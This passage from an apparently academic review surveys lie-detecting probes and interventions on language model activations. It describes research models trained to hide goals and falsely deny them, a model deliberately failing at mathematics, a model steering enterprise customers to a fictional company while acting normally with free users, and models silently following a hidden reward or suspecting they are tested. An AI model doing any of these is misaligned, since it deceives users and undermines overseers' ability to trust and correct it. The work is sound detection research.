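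| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe design | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first probe failed partly because its cut-off, which was based on ordinary chat, was in the wrong place. Its AUROC fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked many lies above honest replies. It also did poorly when a prompt, rather than training, made a model conceal the user's gender, so training alone doesn't explain the drop. The probe that used the question "did you lie?" did well on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused that probe's decline.

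A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favored this model because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

### Deceptive intent or signs of deceptive text

This record may mean that detectors track something about the model's intentions but fail when conditions differ too much from those in their training. Alternatively, they may track features that deceptive text and prompts happen to share, such as a persona, a format or an instruction to lie.

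Good transfer between topics doesn't prove that a probe detects deception. In *Rift* (2026), a linear probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies shared a template, and *Rift* concedes that the probe may have learned the template. A stricter test would train the probe on one format and test it on another. Hopkins and colleagues' detectors did badly on this kind of test.

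Using identical replies removes some shortcuts but not all. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes on two unfamiliar datasets. In one, AI Liar, the honest and deceptive replies are the same word for word and only the system prompt differs. Four of the probes scored above 0.95 there. On role-play, where the content of the replies makes them deceptive, the best probe scored 0.706. One would expect this pattern from probes that detect an instruction to deceive, which a person could detect by reading the prompt.

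A reader can sometimes do better than chance even without such an instruction. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired them all with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Other language models, given only the text, separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to predict which questions Gemma could answer. In the competition, EleutherAI's best detector without access to the model's internals scored 0.926, and a version with access scored 0.945.

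Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a detector can read something about the model itself. In *Telling FIBS*, they trained probes on 163,016 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood. Most of the lies contradicted a well-known fact or something established earlier in the transcript, so the labels did not depend on guesses about a particular model's beliefs. Some of the probes were small neural networks that combined activations from several layers and many tokens, and these outperformed text-based monitors at spotting agents' hidden tasks.

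The researchers then tested the probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They compared each model's false denials with its honest denials of goals it did not have. In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe separated the false denials from the honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94 per cent of the false denials and flagged 3 per cent of the honest ones.

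Nobody could have made that distinction from the transcript alone, so the probe must have used information about the model. This is hard to reconcile with the view that detectors respond only to text that looks deceptive. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models but lower for the other three, at 0.81 and 0.83 for two that concealed the user's gender and 0.63 for one that deliberately failed at mathematics.

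Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the last model may not have believed it had a hidden goal when they asked. When they added an example of its deliberate failure to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also favors the detector, because it attributes an apparent failure to a wrong label. Without an independent test of what the model believed, it is hard to tell whether the detector or the label was wrong.

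One model was trained to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. With users on the free tier, it behaved like the original model. The probe detected 94 per cent of its false denials of this goal to enterprise customers, at a false positive rate of 2 per cent, but flagged only 2 per cent of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues propose that the model believes it has the goal only when dealing with an enterprise customer.

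The probe might instead have detected that the denials were rehearsed. The researchers trained these models to deny their own goals, and this training could leave traces in the activations whether or not the model represents the denial as false. The Bird Labs result fits this explanation too, because training kept the model close to its original behavior with free users. A useful control would be a model trained to deny a goal it didn't have. If the probe also flagged those denials, it would be responding to the training rather than to deception.

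A test that did not use probes suggests that the scores were not entirely a quirk of the probes. The researchers also asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Across the eight models, this measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as the 0.908 of one of the best probe designs. The models' predictions of what to say next therefore contained similar information about which denials were false.

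The evidence suggests that many probes trained on one format of lie detect surface features, while the more broadly trained probes in the hidden-goal tests read the model's own state. Neither group of results shows that the probes detect intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues define their target as statements the model believes are false, and say they do not aim to detect an intention to deceive. Distinguishing intent from believed falsehood would require testing probes on falsehoods written without intent to mislead, as in fiction, and on true statements meant to mislead. A probe that detects intent would flag only the true statements meant to mislead.

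## Intervention experiments: whether the model uses the state that was read

A probe can correctly read information in a model's own state that the model never uses, and such information is hard to call a thought. Researchers test whether a model uses a state by changing it and checking whether the model's behavior changes as the reading predicts.

### Why decoding is not enough

Researchers who decode brain activity often assume that if a decoder can recover some information from a pattern of activity, the pattern probably represents that information. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this assumption the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. Decoding shows only that a state carries the information. In their view, the state represents something only if it also plays a role in the system because it carries that information.

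Vision is a good test of the dictum because neuroscientists already know roughly what many visual areas do. Most cells in the area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, but fewer than half of those in V1, the primary visual cortex, do, so motion should be easier to decode from V5/MT+. But in one study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, decoders were right 86 per cent of the time with scans of V1 and only 65 per cent with scans of V5/MT+. The likely cause is a bias in how the early visual areas respond to different directions, which a decoder can use even if the brain doesn't.

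Researchers usually choose linear classifiers to decode brain activity because a neuron could compute the same kind of weighted sum. They infer that whatever the classifier finds is also available to the rest of the brain. One could defend linear probes of language models in the same way, since a later layer could pick out the same direction. Ritchie and colleagues object to the inference about the brain because a linear classifier will use any difference that helps it separate the examples, and the brain may not rely on that difference.

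Behavior provides better evidence of whether the information is used. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, people judged shapes while in a scanner, and a decoder could recover the category of shape from two visual areas. It succeeded in the lateral occipital cortex only on trials where the person answered correctly. In the retinotopic cortex it did equally well on correct and incorrect trials, which suggests that people were not relying on the information there.

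Even a close match between a decoder's output and behavior does not show that the brain uses the decoded information, because a brain area may hold information that merely accompanies the information the brain uses. Ritchie and colleagues would like decoders to be tied to a psychological model of how people respond. For example, people should respond faster to the items that a decoder places furthest from its dividing line, and two studies found that they do. Researchers who study language models can test more directly whether a model uses the information, by overwriting an activation and running the model again.

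### What would make a state a belief

After their tests of truth probes on negated statements, the same two philosophers set out what a better probe should look for. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that a state should meet before anyone treats it as a belief:

- accuracy: readings of the state are mostly right on matters where the model should know the truth;
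- coherence: the readings fit together, so that a paraphrase gets the same verdict and a negation gets the opposite one;
- uniformity: the same method of reading works across different subjects, such as cities and numbers;
- use: the model relies on the state when it works out what to write.

Each condition is a matter of degree. Researchers need to know the right answer to check accuracy, but not to check coherence. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that accepts both "even" and "odd" is incoherent.

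Uniformity, which means that a model keeps track of truth in the same way across subjects, mainly helps the person reading the model. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might instead do this differently for every subject. It would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single probe could find them all. So when a probe fails on a new subject, the model may still have a view that the probe can't read.

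To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers pushed the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that it had been relying on the belief. Beliefs are harder to test this way than grammar. Changing a noun's representation from plural to singular should change the next verb from "are" to "is", but the effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one could respond differently to the same change.

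A state can be easy to decode even if the model doesn't use it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found such a state in GPT-2, an early language model. They gave it texts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which it usually completes with "Mary". Inside each layer, GPT-2 expands a list of 768 numbers into 3,072 and then multiplies them by a matrix that reduces them to 768 again. This matrix maps at least 2,304 independent directions to zero, so changes along them can't affect anything later in the model. One of these directions still clearly separated texts that named Mary first from texts that named John first, but changing the activation along it had no effect on the output.

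GPT-2 uses the order of the names, but it gets the order from somewhere other than the idle direction. A probe on the idle direction would be right about what the model was tracking only because the information there matches the copy the model uses.

Two conflicting pieces of information can also be readable at once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a conversation in which the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to calculate a sum with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the tool was rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The researchers estimated how much each dictionary feature contributed to the model's answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 and in 92 were both active, but the answer the model had worked out before calling the tool had more influence. Someone who found only the "92" feature would have known what the tool returned but predicted the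 wrong answer from the model.

### Whether inner states settle the content

A more fundamental objection is that no inner state, whether or not it is used, determines what a thought is about. *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content* (Rainey 2025) draws on several philosophers who hold this view, called externalism. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that matches ours except for the chemistry of one substance, which in Rainey's version is gold. A person on each planet could have the same beliefs about a ring but be thinking about different metals. In an example based on Tyler Burge, Donald believes he has gout but not arthritis. Whether he is mistaken depends on how the people around him use the word "arthritis", so the answer could differ without any difference inside Donald. Andy Clark and David Chalmers add that a notebook someone relies on can serve as part of that person's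 memory, which no brain scan would capture.

Rainey concludes that the brain alone is not enough to identify mental content, and that "mind reading" devices really predict mental states from data. The main danger would then be that people trust these predictions over what the person says.

Rainey's own article contains part of the reply. Rainey accepts there that brain activity allows predictions about content, and aims only to cast doubt on the idea that the brain is enough. In practice, someone trying to read a thought rarely has only the brain to go on. An investigator knows which planet the suspect lives on, and researchers train decoders by pairing brain activity with things people see and hear, which supplies much of the missing link to the world. Ienca's example of the private diary is similar, since its words get their meaning partly from outside the page. Rainey would answer that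 the words are at least there to be read, whereas it is unclear whether mental content is in the brain at all. But brain activity is also there to be recorded, and interpreting either one takes outside information.

Externalism does not clearly count against thoughts in language models either. Herrmann and Levinstein note that Mandelkern and Linzen use externalist arguments to argue that a model's words can refer, while Piantadosi and Hill argue that models can have meaning because of the roles that concepts play inside them.

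The objection limits what an intervention can establish. Altering the state behind the word "gold" would change a person's behavior in the same way on either planet, so the experiment would show how the state affects behavior but not which metal the state is about. Knowing the effect is enough to answer many questions about language models, such as whether a suspicion of being tested affected a decision.

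### Changing a planned rhyme

Researchers often change a model's state by steering, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to an activation while the model runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their verbalizer to decide what to add:

1. They took the verbalizer's description of an activation and edited the part they wanted to change.
2. They turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, using the network that rebuilds activations from text.
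3. They subtracted one from the other to get the difference, Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original).
4. They added this difference to the model's real activation h, scaled to a chosen strength α:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The bars stand for length, so at α = 0.5 the added part is half as long as the activation. The subtraction should remove most of what the two descriptions share, including confabulations such as the white jacket, and leave the effect of the edit.

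They tried this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of that line, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, then steered the model only at the line break.

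At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared as the rhyme, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". One line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Neither word rhymes with "grab it", so the model would have been unlikely to produce either without the edit. This is good evidence that information at the line break can influence how the next line ends.

However, steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd. One line ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and another added a parenthetical note saying the humor was intentional. The edit apparently introduced a new word without a coherent plan for reaching it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be lost when the text is converted to an activation.

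A stricter version of the experiment supports the first explanation. The researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, scaled to the original length, instead of adding a difference. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, where earlier research had located the planning at a particular layer, the same replacement at that layer consistently produced "mouse". The reading of Haiku 3.5 therefore has stronger support than the reading of Opus 4.6.

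Even if an edit succeeds, the model might not have been planning a rhyme. The edited description used the word "mouse" many times, so steering might have made that word more likely anyway.

### Changing what the model expects to be rewarded

Another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids this problem, because the words they edited do not appear in the predicted answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the verbalizer's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of a single token and steered the model with the averaged result. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random direction, and every answer was still a number.

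The description evidently picked out something that affected the choice, but it is less clear that the edit made the model believe even numbers would be penalized. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number, as the user had asked, so an edit that only erased the information about the reward would have had the same effect. Asking for any whole number would separate the two explanations, because only a model that expected a penalty for even numbers should then have a new reason to favor odd ones.

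The behavior also changed with the size of the reward and with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Tests of evaluation awareness

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to check than a rhyme, because its reply may contain no single word or number to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore varied conditions that should make Opus 4.6 more or less suspicious and checked whether the verbalizer's descriptions changed accordingly. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the transcript as showing suspicion if a grader found it in any of those descriptions.

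The first of three comparisons was between evaluations and real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4 per cent) of Anthropic staff using the model for coding, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never expressed suspicion in words.

They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For instance, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

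Finally, they computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matching prompt that did not say so. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting a small multiple of this difference at every layer. On all six evaluations they sampled, adding it raised the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the share. This held even for tests such as GPQA, where the model wrote nothing about being evaluated.

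These results agree, but they mostly test whether the reading changes with the state, not whether the model uses that state. The steering changed the same activations that the verbalizer reads, so the descriptions could have changed even if the model did not use the suspicion. The other comparisons changed the text, and the verbalizer might have responded only to the text's style.

The best evidence that the model uses the state comes from further steering results on three evaluations where the unsteered model sometimes voiced suspicion. Stronger steering away from awareness steadily reduced both the awareness in the verbalizer's descriptions and the suspicion in what the model wrote.

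Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure moves in the right direction. They have no evidence that it is calibrated, so a score of 20 per cent does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20 per cent of the time. The score also depends heavily on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 4 per cent for sets of 50 descriptions would correspond to about one false alarm per 1,200 descriptions. At that rate, using 500 descriptions per transcript would falsely flag a third of transcripts.

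The comparison with real use is also imprecise, because it rests on 2 flags in 50 transcripts. The true rate for coding conversations could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 14 per cent, so an evaluation score just above 5 per cent is not clearly different from the rate in ordinary work.

The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, suspicion appeared more often in what the model wrote than in the descriptions, partly because the 50 tokens came from responses thousands of tokens long. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

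### When an edit works through an unused pathway

An edit can change behavior exactly as predicted even if the model was not using the edited state. Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in interventions. Bolukbasi and colleagues had earlier used the phrase "interpretability illusion" for a different problem, in which a neuron's apparent meaning depended on the dataset.

Makelov and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that turns an input x into three numbers, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. Its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which always equals x, and only h₃ carries the input to the output. A probe could read the input perfectly from h₁, but h₁ doesn't affect the output because its weight is zero. They call h₂ dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

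Suppose a researcher believes that the network stores its input along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. To test this, the researcher runs the network on the input 1 but replaces the activation's position along that direction with the position from a run on the input 5. The two runs differ by 4 on h₁ and not at all on h₂. Because the direction weights h₁ and h₂ equally, the edit adds 2 to each.

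| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with h₃ taken from the run on 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, edited along the halfway direction | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last edit gives an output of 5, which seems to confirm the researcher's belief, even though h₃, the only number the network was using, is still 1. The edit used the difference in h₁ to switch on h₂, which no real input does.

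Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2. They looked for the direction in which an edit did most to make the model give the wrong name. They searched both the 3,072 hidden activations inside one layer and the activation passed between layers. The table shows how much each edit reduced the model's preference for the right name. A figure above 100 per cent means that, on average, the model preferred the wrong name after the edit.

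| Where they edited | Along the direction found | After removing its idle part | Whole list replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded list inside the layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Activation between layers | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Inside the layer, removing the idle part of the direction eliminated most of the effect, although that part has no effect by itself. Replacing the whole list slightly strengthened the right answer, so the layer was probably not contributing to the choice in the way the edit suggested. The researchers could still find such directions after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The direction between layers passed the same checks, and the researchers recommend editing there because a dormant pathway is less likely to produce the result.

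In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that the effects it describes are ordinary facts about the geometry of activations, and that a genuine direction can fail the check for idle parts. In the tiny network, even the h₃ direction has an idle part, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed this part and repeated the edit from 1 to 5, the output was only 1.8.

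That figure depends on the length of the direction. Removing the idle part shortens the direction to about 0.45 of its original length, and Wu and colleagues used the shortened version. Makelov and colleagues define an edit by a direction of length 1, and at that length the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction would then pass the check too, because removing the idle part leaves only one direction in this network, so the example is too small to show whether the check works.

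Wu and colleagues are more persuasive about the size of the effect in GPT-2. The edit inside the layer made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would treat as a null result. The percentages in the table can also make a small change look large. If the probability of the right name fell from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent, the model's preference for it would halve, but the model would still choose it. Makelov and colleagues respond that several parts of a model often share a task, so a part that consistently halves the preference still matters.

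For reading thoughts, what the network did before the edit matters more than the dispute over the word "illusion". Given how the tiny network is described, both sides can agree that only h₃ carried the input in the unedited run. An edit that succeeds through h₂ shows what the network could do, but is not evidence that the network was using that direction before the edit.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the range that real inputs produce. In artificial examples, these unusual activations triggered hidden pathways whose results seemed to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Such activations could also cause changes that went undetected during the test. The researchers also analyzed when these departures from the normal range are harmless.

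Researchers still dispute how often interventions mislead in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this by giving real models extra pathways that have no effect on a set of benchmark prompts. The researchers then know which interventions succeed through the wrong mechanism, and can score methods for detecting them. Other researchers try to prevent misleading results by moving steered activations back into the range the model normally produces.

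Removing a state tests whether the model needed it, which adding a state cannot do. Even if the behavior persists after the removal, the model may have been using the state. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that some parts of a language model act as backups, which become active only when another part stops working.

The rhyme experiment on Opus 4.6 may have produced unnatural activations, because the edit that removed "rabbit" was at least half as long as the activation, and some of the resulting lines were garbled. But a dormant pathway is a less likely explanation, because the experiment changed the activation between layers. The result for Haiku 3.5 is more convincing, since the replacement kept the activation at its normal length and consistently changed the rhyme.
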